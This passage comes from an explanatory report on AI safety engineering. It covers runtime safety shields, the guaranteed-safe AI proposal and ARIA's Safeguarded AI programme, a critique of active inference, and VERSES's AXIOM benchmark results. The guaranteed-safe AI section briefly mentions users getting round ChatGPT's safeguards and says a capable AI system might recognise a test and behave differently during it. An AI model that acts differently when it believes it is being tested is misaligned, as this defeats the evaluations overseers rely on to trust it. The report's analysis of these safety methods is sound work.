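| 100 | 10 seconds | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 63% |
| 10,000 | about 17 minutes | over 99.99% |

Most misreadings do no harm, but if one in a hundred leads the shield to allow a dangerous action, the chance of at least one such action in an hour is about 30%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require the network to misread only about one state in 36,000.

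Real errors are rarely independent. A second sensor may not help much, because fog can affect both sensors at once. A network that has learned to misclassify pedestrians as red lights is worse, because it gives the shield the same wrong input every time.

### Shields for uncertain and open-ended situations

Marra and colleagues say that accounting for uncertainty may require guarantees about probabilities, and that reasoning further ahead can make the computation much harder. A probabilistic shield might allow only actions at least 99% likely to be safe. Yang, Marra and others developed a less strict design, "probabilistic logic shields", which multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

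Consider a car whose network sees a 40% chance of a pedestrian ahead. The agent would drive on with a probability of 90% and brake with a probability of 10%. If driving on is safe only when nobody is there, and braking is always safe, the gentler shield gives driving on a probability of

(0.90 × 0.60) / (0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 1.00) = 0.84

The risk of driving at a pedestrian falls only from 36% to about 34%. A 99% threshold would make the car brake in this case, but also for many shadows. PL-Guard, the language-model filter described earlier, had the same trade-off. A low violation rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports how often the shield intervened needlessly.

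Rules can also change while a system is running, for example when a drone enters an area with a lower speed limit. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) deals with rules that have adjustable values like this limit.

Language-model agents are harder to shield because they can do so many things. Chiatti and colleagues describe methods that steer a model so that its output always fits a given grammar, which can guarantee that a command is well formed but not that it is wise. Temporal logic can go further. A company could require that an agent that has read a private file never sends an email outside the company afterwards:

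G(read private file → G(no outside email))

A shield could enforce this rule exactly by checking each file access and email. But it would block many innocent emails, and it would not stop the agent from posting the private information on a public web page. A rule about web pages would still leave other routes open. If the agent can run code, the shield also has to work out what each program will do. Marra and colleagues observe that software actions and influence over people can affect the world just as a robot's movements can. However, a rule against manipulating someone is much harder to write than a rule about email.

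Shielding is one form of run-time certification, in which a symbolic component checks a system's outputs each time it runs instead of relying on tests before release. A full check may need far more computation than a rough signal used in training. When a full check needs too much computation, Marra and colleagues suggest limits on the probability of failure, certificates for individual components, or guarantees that apply only under stated operating conditions. They consider it an open problem to determine when guarantees about the parts also hold for the whole system.

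### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose applying this reasoning to AI in general, including systems more intelligent than people. Their seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components, all of which the water tank has in miniature:

| Component | In the tank example | A weak version | A strong version |
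|---|---|---|---|
| World model, which predicts the effects of actions | The limits on the flows | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification, which defines acceptable effects | The rules about the level and the valve | Plain-language rules that an opaque AI system interprets | Formal rules whose every part people have audited |
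| Verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification | The game calculation | Improvised tests | A proof, or a proven upper limit on the chance of failure |

Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing can find dangerous behaviour but can't show that none is left. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory.

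The specification also differs from the reward used in ordinary training in that a system must be able to satisfy it completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. An agent told to keep a tank's level within a range can succeed and stop, whereas one told to make as much money as possible can always try for more.

Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim that anyone can yet build a guaranteed-safe general assistant. Their nearer-term examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and software that translates programs between programming languages without changing what they do.

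### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, led ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024. ARIA (2025) described the programme's aim as building "gatekeeper" AI that would identify and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents. One strand would develop the mathematics and software for world models, specifications and proofs. A second, funded by a single £18 million grant, would train AI systems to use them. A third would apply the results to practical problems such as balancing energy networks and planning clinical trials. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reported in April 2025 that nine teams had joined the third strand.

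ARIA cancelled the £18 million grant that autumn, shortly before it was due to choose a recipient. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. A specialised team therefore seemed less useful, because general-purpose models would probably soon be able to do the same work.

ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This undermines the gatekeeper plan, because a gatekeeper controls only the systems that people run behind it. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director in spring 2026, also gave a political reason. She judged in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely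 international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved the £18 million to its mathematical tools and made cybersecurity its first application.

By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Further teams can apply for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. These teams must build software for real use in eight-week cycles, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. A separate team will then attack each system.

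The results so far are mostly foundational. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists more than fifteen theory projects, several now closed. One applied team interviewed over 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes involved, and is now working with companies to develop and test products. ARIA does not yet report any AI system running in a power grid or a hospital with a quantitative safety guarantee. The programme ends in late 2027.

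A gatekeeper was meant to keep AI agents within safe limits. Most of the new work instead uses AI agents to write software that attackers can't break into, whether or not they use AI. Such software could limit the damage a misaligned or misused AI system does, but it would not make the system itself safe.

### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that no adequate model of people and societies exists. Engineers can put limits on the flow through a valve, but an AI adviser to a government affects millions of people who respond to one another. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can contain a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. The verifier can then require safety for all of them, just as the tank's shield accounts for every possible flow.

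This works if the set is small enough. Suppose a car must be safe even if a pedestrian two metres ahead steps into its path at any moment. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared with no reaction time, it could pass such a pedestrian at no more than about 19 km/h. A designer can permit higher speeds by assuming that pedestrians usually stay on the pavement, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. For an adviser to a government, the set of possible reactions may be so wide that the verifier could approve almost no useful advice.

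Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is not convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every relevant possibility. They further argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they will be accurate enough to support a strong guarantee.

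Some harms are also hard to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking harm once a system is trained to reduce that number. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that designers can often specify safety for a whole system even when they can't do so for its parts. Nobody can write a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, for example, but "the car must not hit anyone" is fairly clear. Designers can also use stricter rules than necessary, or have AI systems propose specifications and look for cases where two of them disagree.

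These replies are strongest for physical harms. Even there, a proof that a car will not hit anyone needs a link between "anyone" and the camera image, and if a neural network supplies that link, the perception problem returns. For harms such as manipulation or unfairness, people also have to agree on what to forbid. In the thesis, Ammann treats this as a problem for social science as well as mathematics, and asks how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable.

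The third objection is that proofs take a lot of effort, even for fairly simple software, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. They expected AI to take over much of the work, and AI systems now produce long machine-checked proofs in mathematics, which supports that expectation. Ammann describes a similar division of labour for physical systems. An AI system searches for a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies safety, and a small trusted program checks it. One kind of certificate uses a quantity that always falls until the system reaches a safe state, much like the height of a ball settling in a bowl, which shows that the system must end up there. Finding such a quantity for a power grid may be very hard, but checking it is much easier.

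Even if proofs become easier to produce, people must still check the specifications and assumptions, and Ammann expects the need for trust to concentrate there. Easier proofs also do not make a camera more accurate or a model of society more complete. Software is a sensible place for ARIA to start because it usually does not depend on a camera. An earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, provides some evidence that the approach works. Formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter designed to carry a crew. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting hardware properties that the proofs did not cover.

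## How an active-inference agent chooses what to do

Shields restrict an agent's actions from outside, however the agent chooses them. In active inference, the agent chooses by scoring each possible plan against its own preferences and by how much it expects to learn. In a simple maze, such an agent checks a cue before choosing which arm to enter. A reward-seeking agent that plans for what it will learn does the same, so the method is less distinctive than its supporters often suggest. The computation needed for planning also grows quickly as problems get larger.

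### From observations to beliefs

The standard example is a T-shaped maze. The agent starts in the centre, a prize lies in the left or right arm, and a cue at the foot of the T shows which arm. The prize's location is a hidden state, which affects what the agent observes but which the agent can't observe directly.

*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) describes the agent's generative model as three sets of probabilities, which cover the starting state, how each action changes the state, and what the agent observes in each state. With four locations and two possible sides for the prize, the maze has eight states.

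Suppose earlier trials have left the agent 70% sure that the prize is on the right. It visits a cue that is correct 90% of the time, and the cue points left. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier belief in each state by the chance of seeing this cue in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

| Prize | Belief before | Chance of this cue | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
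| Left | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

The products add up to 0.34, the model's probability of a left-pointing cue. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, so less probable observations are more surprising. Here the surprise is −ln 0.34, or 1.08.

With two states, the exact calculation is trivial. But a model with 80 unknown quantities, each with ten possible values, would need a sum of 10⁸⁰ terms, as de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, points out. The agent therefore looks for an approximate belief, q, that makes the variational free energy as low as possible:

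F(q) = Σ q(s) · [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Here s is a hidden state, o is the observation, and p(o, s) is the entry in the "Product" column. Since p(o, s) equals p(s | o) times p(o), one can rewrite the formula as

F(q) = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

The first term is the surprise. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the approximate belief is from the exact one. It is never negative, so F can never be lower than the surprise, and the two are equal only when the belief is exact. For the left-pointing cue, different beliefs give these values:

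| Belief that the prize is on the right | Free energy |
|---|---|
| 70% (no change) | 1.64 |
| 50% | 1.29 |
| 21% (exact answer) | 1.08 |
| 5% (overreaction) | 1.18 |

Changing the belief can close the gap between F and the surprise, but it can't make the cue itself less surprising. In larger problems, engineers restrict q to a simple family of distributions, so a gap usually remains.

The agent can learn the model's probabilities too, mostly by counting. If it starts with a count of one for each side and then finds the prize on the right in eight trials, the counts are nine and one, and it starts the next trial 90% sure the prize is on the right.

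### Scoring a plan

Variational free energy needs an actual observation, but a plan's observations lie in the future. The agent therefore predicts what it might observe under each plan and averages over the possibilities. The result is the plan's expected free energy, and lower is better:

G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − E[KL(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))]

Here π is the plan, and E is the average over predicted observations. C is the preference distribution, which gives high probability to observations the agent should seek. The first average is the preference value. The second is the information gain, the expected change in the agent's beliefs about hidden states. Settling a question with two equally likely answers gives an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. *Planning and navigation as active inference* uses a longer version of the formula that adds credit for "novelty", meaning observations that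 would improve the model's own probabilities.

The same quantity has a second standard form:

G(π) = KL[q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + E[H(p(o | s))]

The first term, called risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The second, called ambiguity, is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the state. Ambiguity is high in fog, for example, because one scene can produce many different images. The two forms are equal because the information gain is the total uncertainty about the observation minus the ambiguity.

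The agent then gives each plan a probability proportional to e^(−G), picks one at random with those probabilities, and carries out only that plan's first action. After the next observation, it updates its beliefs and scores the plans again.

### Guess, or check the cue?

In the version of the maze that van Oostrum and colleagues work through, the cue is always right. The correct arm yields a prize 98% of the time and a loss otherwise, and the wrong arm does the reverse. The probabilities they publish correspond to log-preferences (values of ln C, up to a constant) of 1 for a prize, 0 for neither and −1 for a loss. If the agent has no idea which arm is correct, its first move scores as follows. The total is −G, so here higher is better:

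| First move | Preference value | Information gain | Total | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| Enter the left arm | 0 | 0.595 | 0.595 | 27% |
| Enter the right arm | 0 | 0.595 | 0.595 | 27% |
| Visit the cue | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 30% |

Visiting the cue first scores only slightly better than going straight to an arm, because entering an arm also reveals where the prize is. This margin understates the cue's usefulness, because it counts the information the cue provides but not the better choice that information allows. Each plan in this standard scheme is a fixed list of moves. The plan "cue, then right arm" goes right whatever the cue shows, so the agent predicts only a 50% chance of a prize.

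A more elaborate scheme, called sophisticated inference, plans a separate response to each possible observation. Suppose the trial ends when the agent enters an arm, and suppose visiting the cue has a cost, such as a walk through cold water, that lowers its log-preference. One can then calculate how high this cost must be before guessing becomes better:

| Belief in the better arm | Score for guessing | Score for checking the cue first, at no cost | Highest cost worth paying | Highest cost if only reward counted |
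|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.595 | 1.653 | 1.058 | 0.960 |
| 90% | 1.029 | 1.285 | 0.256 | 0.192 |
| 99% | 0.976 | 1.016 | 0.040 | 0.019 |

An agent with no idea where the prize is should check the cue unless the penalty for visiting it exceeds the prize's value. An agent that is 90% sure of the location should guess if the penalty exceeds about a quarter of the prize's value. In this version, a reliable cue is always worth checking if there is no penalty.

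In repeated trials, simulated agents behave much as expected from these numbers. *Making the Environment an Informative Place* describes an agent that checked the cue at first and stopped once it had learned where the prize usually was. An agent that ignored its own uncertainty would go straight to an arm and be wrong half the time until it learned by trial and error.

### The dark room

Active inference as an engineering method needs only the model, the preferences and the two formulas. Friston's free-energy principle is the much broader claim that systems that stay intact behave as though they were limiting surprise. De Vries explains that its derivation assumes that the system's states change partly at random, that the system stays within a limited range of conditions over long periods, and that a boundary of sensory and active states separates its inside from its surroundings. De Vries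 also notes that treating the system's internal states as beliefs is a further interpretation that the equations do not require.

A long-standing objection is that an organism that avoids surprise should find a dark, empty room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen. The usual reply is that surprise depends on what the organism expects. An animal that expects to be fed and warm would find starving in the dark very surprising. *Generalised free energy and active inference* similarly argues that artificial agents are unlikely to select plans that miss their preferred outcomes, because such plans violate their prior beliefs.

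The arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose the preference distribution gives 90% to being fed and 10% to being hungry, and ignore information gain. Staying in the room, where the agent is certain to go hungry, scores −ln 0.1, or 2.30. Going out, with a 70% chance of finding food, scores 0.76, and the lower score is better. If the two preferences are swapped, the same agent stays in the room.

So prior preferences do rule out the dark room if someone has chosen suitable ones, but the general instruction to avoid surprise contributes little. The information term gives the agent a further reason to leave, but only while there is something to learn outside. The reply also uses "surprise" in two senses. If an agent correctly predicts that it will be hungry tomorrow, hunger is unsurprising under its model of the world but still a bad match for its preferences. Van Oostrum and colleagues therefore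 keep the preference distribution separate from the generative model.

This is not a serious problem for engineers, since any method for building agents needs a goal from somewhere. It is a bigger problem for the free-energy principle as an explanation of animal behaviour. If researchers infer an animal's expectations from whatever it does, no behaviour could count against the theory. To test it, they would need independent evidence of what the animal expects, for example from its physiology.

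The principle remains contentious even among people who work on it. Maxwell Ramstead, one of its leading proponents, wrote in the abstract for a University of Twente *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026) that in some respects it "has yet to live up to the hype". In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accepted the results of one technical critique as accurate but denied that they undermined the principle. Whether the principle is correct and whether robots built with active inference work well are separate questions.

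### How it compares with reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, and it is easy to turn rewards into preferences. Let R(o) be the reward for an observation, and set

C(o) = e^(βR(o)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β sets how strong the preferences are. Then ln C(o) = βR(o) − ln Z. The constant ln Z is the same for every plan of a given length, so it does not affect which plan is best. Dividing by β, minimising G is the same as maximising

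expected reward + (1/β) × information gain

This is reinforcement learning with an exploration bonus, an extra reward for learning something. Reinforcement-learning researchers have often proposed such bonuses, and 1/β plays the same role as the weight they give the bonus. Whoever sets the strength of the agent's preferences also sets how much it explores, although supporters of active inference say that it balances exploration and reward without a separate adjustment.

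*Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* contrasts an agent that visits the cue with a "purely goal directed agent" that goes straight to an arm. This fairly describes an agent that ignores what it could learn, but a reward-maximiser that plans ahead will visit the cue because doing so wins more prizes. The last column of the table above shows that, when it has no idea where the prize is, it accepts a penalty of up to 0.960 even without a bonus for information.

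*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) gives a general version of this argument. The best reward-seeking policy accounts for how future observations will change the agent's beliefs, so it already explores as much as is useful. The standard active-inference agent plans as if it could not update its beliefs along the way, and the information term partly makes up for this. Wei proves a limit on how much reward the agent loses as a result. This is a notable concession because Wei works at VERSES, the company that promotes active inference.

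Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) reach a compatible result in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. When states are hidden, the standard scheme can choose the reward-maximising action if it plans one step ahead, but not if it plans further. Sophisticated inference can choose reward-maximising actions over any finite number of steps. Friston co-wrote the paper, so this result also comes from the method's supporters.

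Wei also warns that the information term can distract an agent from its task. The maze table shows a mild case, in which an agent that is 90% sure which arm holds the reward will give up as much as 0.256 in reward to see the cue, although the cue improves its expected reward by only 0.192.

A stronger case arises when preferences are weak. Suppose C gives 80% to a prize and 20% to no prize. Plan A wins the prize for certain. Plan B has an 80% chance of winning it, depending on a hidden fact that the result would reveal. Plan A has a risk of −ln 0.8, or 0.22. Plan B's predicted outcomes match the preferences exactly, so its risk is zero. Neither plan has any ambiguity, so the agent chooses plan B. If C gives the prize 99% instead, plan A's risk is 0.01 and plan B's is 0.43, so the agent chooses plan A. A designer who means "the prize is good" must therefore be careful about what the probability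 implies.

De Vries argues that active inference still has an advantage, because it is hard to design a reward function that works in every situation, whereas preferences are part of the agent's model and the agent can learn them from experience. De Vries accepts that reinforcement learning can represent uncertainty and explore, but says it usually does so through added components. Using one model for everything may well make a system easier to build, but it does not remove the difficulty of specifying goals, because someone still has to supply the preferences or choose the experience from which the agent learns them.

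### Where the information term comes from

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) showed that the argument supporters often give for the information term has an invalid last step. They present the term as a consequence of minimising free energy. An organism minimises free energy now, they say, so it must choose plans that will minimise free energy later, and G measures that later free energy.

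They extended variational free energy into the future in the most direct way, keeping its terms and averaging over predicted observations. With p̃ for the agent's model of the future, adjusted to include its preferences, this "free energy of the future" and the expected free energy are

FEF = E[ln q(s | o) − ln p̃(o, s)]

G = E[ln q(s | π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

In the first formula, q is the belief after the observation, and in the second it is the belief before it. Subtracting one from the other leaves exactly the information gain, so

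G = FEF − information gain

The FEF contains the information gain with a plus sign, so an agent that minimised it would seek its preferred outcomes while learning as little as possible. In perception, variational free energy sensibly penalises beliefs that move further than the evidence warrants. In planning, the same penalty discourages the agent from making observations that might change its beliefs. G encourages exploration because its definition subtracts the information gain, not because exploration follows from minimising free energy.

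Variational free energy, F, is useful because it is never below the surprise, so a low F guarantees a low surprise. G lacks this guarantee because it usually lies below the expected surprise, measured against the agent's preferences. An agent can therefore lower G by learning more without getting any closer to what it prefers.

Millidge and colleagues propose another score, the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires. This score keeps the information term and has a clearer rationale than G, though they do not argue against using G.

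Defenders have since looked for a better derivation. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) treats planning as ordinary free-energy minimisation in an enlarged model. As de Vries summarises the result, the enlarged model combines the agent's model of the future with its preferences and two "epistemic priors". One prior favours plans that keep many future states possible, and the other favours states that produce clear observations. Minimising ordinary free energy in this model gives plan probabilities that depend on G, on a penalty for straying from what the model predicts, and on habit.

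The derivation partly resolves the objection by showing that one kind of calculation can handle both perception and planning, so engineers can use the same software for both. But de Vries says the result is so neat because of the specific form of the epistemic priors. The preference for information is still an assumption, but it is now part of the model rather than the score.

Researchers also disagree about whether the different versions of G are consistent with one another. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) examined four formulations and identified two settings. In the first, all four follow from a single definition, but nobody had justified that definition. Designers also cannot choose preferences freely in this setting. For example, if a sensor is wrong 2% of the time, no state of the world makes it report a prize 99.9% of the time, so a preference for that rate is incompatible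 with the model. In the second setting, a justification exists but covers only two of the formulations.

These disputes matter less for engineering than they may seem to, because a score can be useful without following from a theory of life. However, the lack of an agreed derivation weakens the claim that active inference has a principled basis for exploration while its rivals rely on improvised bonuses, so the evidence has to come from performance.

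### Why planning becomes expensive

The maze agent has four possible moves at each step, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 plans with two moves. Each further move multiplies the number by four. If the agent also plans a response to each of two possible observations at every step, it has eight branches per step instead of four:

| Moves ahead | Fixed plans | Branches with two possible observations per move |
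|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 10 | about 1 million | about 1.1 billion |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.2 quintillion |

The better planner is therefore also the more expensive one.

Each step of prediction also takes more computation as the number of states grows. For every action, the model needs a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every state. With eight states and four actions, the table has 256 entries. Adding ten yes-or-no facts about the maze, such as whether a door is open, would raise the number of states to 8,192 and the number of entries to about 268 million. The problem is worse for physical robots. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (Mengers, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of replacing a six-axis arm and simple gripper with a humanoid that has two dexterous hands, which exponentially increases the computation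 needed for planning. Reinforcement-learning agents that plan with a model of the world face the same growth.

Deep active inference replaces the large tables with neural networks. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) examines designs in which one network, the critic, learns to estimate the expected free energy of each action. The agent can then compare actions without working through every possible future, much as reinforcement-learning agents do with networks that estimate future reward. In one variant the critic estimates only reward, which makes the agent even more like a reinforcement-learning agent. Deep active inference can handle larger problems, but the estimates may be wrong, and the agent loses some of the explicit probabilities that made the original method attractive.

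Message passing reduces the computation needed for exact or nearly exact results when each variable directly affects only a few others. De Vries gives an example with seven variables, each with ten possible values. Calculating the probability of one value of one variable directly requires adding a million terms. If each part of the model instead sums over its own variables and passes on only the result, about 1,200 terms are enough. The saving shrinks when many variables depend directly on one another. Message passing makes each prediction easier to compute, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of plans.

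Engineers at Eindhoven University of Technology have built this into RxInfer, an open-source toolbox. It updates a part of the model only when new information reaches that part, and it can stop at any moment and return its current best beliefs. This could suit a robot that has to act before it has finished calculating.

AICON, a method from Mengers and colleagues that is related to active inference, chooses actions without searching through future plans or scoring them by expected free energy. It connects estimates of, for example, the positions of a robot's hand, a cube and a drawer, then moves the robot in the direction that most improves the chance of reaching the goal, given its current estimates. If the drawer is closed, opening it gives the largest immediate improvement, so the steps happen in a workable order without an explicit plan. A real robot using AICON has opened drawers and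 rearranged blocks. Because the method doesn't look ahead, it can get stuck where a planner would find a detour.

De Vries says that the engineering case for active inference "remains largely unvalidated". Only small experiments support most of the claimed advantages, including principled exploration and coping with limited computing power, and the 2026 paper contains no comparisons with other methods. VERSES has published such comparisons for AXIOM, a system that learns to play simple video games. De Vries adds that even RxInfer, which De Vries calls the most mature open-source tool of its kind, falls short of what engineers expect from production software.

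## AXIOM and the benchmark claims of VERSES

AXIOM is a system that learns to play simple video games by modelling the objects on the screen, without a neural network. VERSES, the company that did most to promote active inference, published it in 2025 as evidence that the approach could compete with deep learning. In a test of ten games, AXIOM scored far higher than two neural systems in four, the same or somewhat higher in four, and lower in two. But VERSES designed the games to match AXIOM's assumptions, and AXIOM usually scored higher when its developers removed the term that rewards it for seeking information. VERSES stopped its AI research in June 2026 because it could not raise enough money.

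### From pixels to objects and interactions

AXIOM (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) has four modules. Each is a mixture model, which treats its data as coming from several clusters and works out what those clusters are.

The slot mixture model finds the objects in each frame of the game. A frame has 33,600 pixels (210 × 160), and five numbers describe each pixel: the amounts of red, green and blue, and two coordinates. The model assigns every pixel to one of up to 32 slots. For example, the pixels of a yellow paddle go in the same slot because they have similar colours and lie close together. Each slot then stores ten numbers about its object: two each for position, velocity and size, three for colour, and one for how long the object has been out of sight.

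The identity mixture model sorts the objects into types by colour and size. Two red squares of the same size count as the same type, so AXIOM applies what it learns about one to the other.

The transition mixture model predicts motion. It keeps a library of up to 500 simple movements, such as falling or sliding left, each of which is a linear rule:

next state = D · current state + b

D is a table of fixed numbers and b is a list of constants. Suppose an apple is 50 pixels from the top of the screen and falling at 4 pixels per frame, and its speed increases by 1 each frame. A rule that adds the speed to the position and 1 to the speed puts the apple at 54 pixels in the next frame, falling at 5. All objects share the library, so AXIOM can use the same rule for a falling rock. A bounce needs a different rule because the direction changes suddenly. AXIOM represents curved or broken paths as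 a series of simple pieces.

The recurrent mixture model predicts which movement comes next. It can have up to 5,000 clusters, each describing a kind of situation by an object's type, position and velocity, the type and distance of its nearest neighbour, the player's action, the reward, and the movement that followed. If a ball hits a paddle and bounces up, AXIOM can store that event as a cluster and predict another bounce when a similar situation arises.

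### How AXIOM grows, merges and plans

AXIOM starts with few clusters and adds more as it plays. For each new observation y, it finds the existing cluster that makes y most probable, then creates a new cluster if

log p(y | best cluster) < log p₀(y) + log α

where p₀(y) is the probability density of y under an empty cluster and α sets how readily the model grows. Suppose the best cluster gives y a density of 0.002, an empty one gives it 0.05, and α is 0.1. The threshold is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so AXIOM creates a new cluster. If the best cluster had given y a density of 0.01, AXIOM would have updated that cluster instead. It learns from each frame once and does not need to store old frames for further training, as many neural systems do.

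On its own, this process would produce thousands of clusters that each describe one event. Every 500 frames, AXIOM therefore tries merging similar clusters in the recurrent model, and keeps a merge if the smaller model predicts rewards and movements at least as well on simulated data. For example, AXIOM may lose a point when the ball reaches the bottom left of the screen, and again when it reaches the bottom right. Merging the two clusters gives one that covers the whole bottom edge, so AXIOM also predicts a penalty in the middle, where it has never missed the ball.

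To choose an action, AXIOM simulates possible futures up to 32 steps ahead. With three actions available, there are about 1.9 quadrillion sequences of that length, far too many to compare. It samples 512, half of them at random and most of the others from actions that did well in earlier plans, and simulates each one three times. It scores each sequence by

Σ 0.99^τ × (predicted reward + 0.1 × information gain)

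where τ counts the steps from now. AXIOM carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. The information gain measures how much AXIOM expects to learn about its clusters, so it encourages the agent to try interactions it has rarely seen.

This is the reward-plus-bonus form of expected free energy. Heins and colleagues set the weight of 0.1 by hand, so balancing exploration and reward did need a separate adjustment.

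### The Gameworld 10k test

Heins and colleagues created ten games for the test, with help from a large language model. Bounce is like Pong, Impact is like Breakout, and Aviate is like Flappy Bird. In Cross, the player crosses an eight-lane road, and in Gold, the player collects coins while avoiding dogs. Players gain a point for a success and lose one for a failure. Each system could take 10,000 steps per game, which is about 12 minutes of play for a person.

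The two rivals were neural systems designed to learn from little data. BBF learns directly which actions lead to reward. DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind, learns a model of the game and uses it to practise. Every system played each game ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in a run. The table gives the average and standard deviation of each system's total reward, and includes three altered versions of AXIOM. One ignores information gain, one never merges clusters, and one has a preset distance at which objects affect each other.

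| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, no information gain | AXIOM, no merging | AXIOM, preset distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 | −71 ± 16 | −87 ± 12 | −76 ± 13 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 | 8 ± 19 | 8 ± 3 | 34 ± 12 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 | −7 ± 3 | −34 ± 25 | −18 ± 21 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 | −32 ± 2 | −67 ± 3 | −22 ± 4 |
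| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 | 190 ± 16 | 165 ± 14 | 234 ± 16 |
| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 | 200 ± 20 | 141 ± 19 | 209 ± 19 |
| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 | 207 ± 17 | 45 ± 15 | 189 ± 16 |
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 | 216 ± 11 | 48 ± 13 | 231 ± 28 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 | 181 ± 72 | 197 ± 21 | 192 ± 9 |
| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 | −43 ± 26 | −45 ± 5 | −38 ± 25 |
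| Sum of averages | 712 | 15 | 21 | 849 | 371 | 935 |

AXIOM's lead in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt is too large to be due to chance. In Gold and Hunt, neither BBF nor DreamerV3 made much progress within 10,000 steps. Heins and colleagues then gave both models 100,000 steps in these two games. In Hunt, BBF matched AXIOM's earlier score, but DreamerV3 still made no measurable progress. In Gold, both models learned but levelled off below AXIOM's score.

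AXIOM's results are weaker in the remaining games. It ties with BBF in Aviate and with DreamerV3 in Jump, and its leads in Bounce and Impact are small compared with the variation between runs. In Cross and Drive, it averages less than both rivals. The shortfall is clearest against DreamerV3 in Cross and against BBF in Drive, while the other two gaps could be partly due to chance. Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM's average is higher or on par in every game, but their table contradicts this.

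VERSES's *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM ‘Digital Brain’*, a paper for non-specialists, goes further and claims that AXIOM did better across all ten games. It also calls the rivals Google DeepMind's "top AI models". DreamerV3 is a specialised game-learning system, so beating it does not show that AXIOM can compete with Google's most capable models.

The word "mastering" is also too strong for some games. In Aviate, the published rules list only a penalty for crashing, so a score of −90 means about 90 crashes, or about one every 110 steps. That total includes the early steps, when AXIOM was still learning. In Cross, a player who waits safely at the bottom of the screen should score about zero, which is better than the score of any system in the table.

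### Was it active inference or knowledge of objects?

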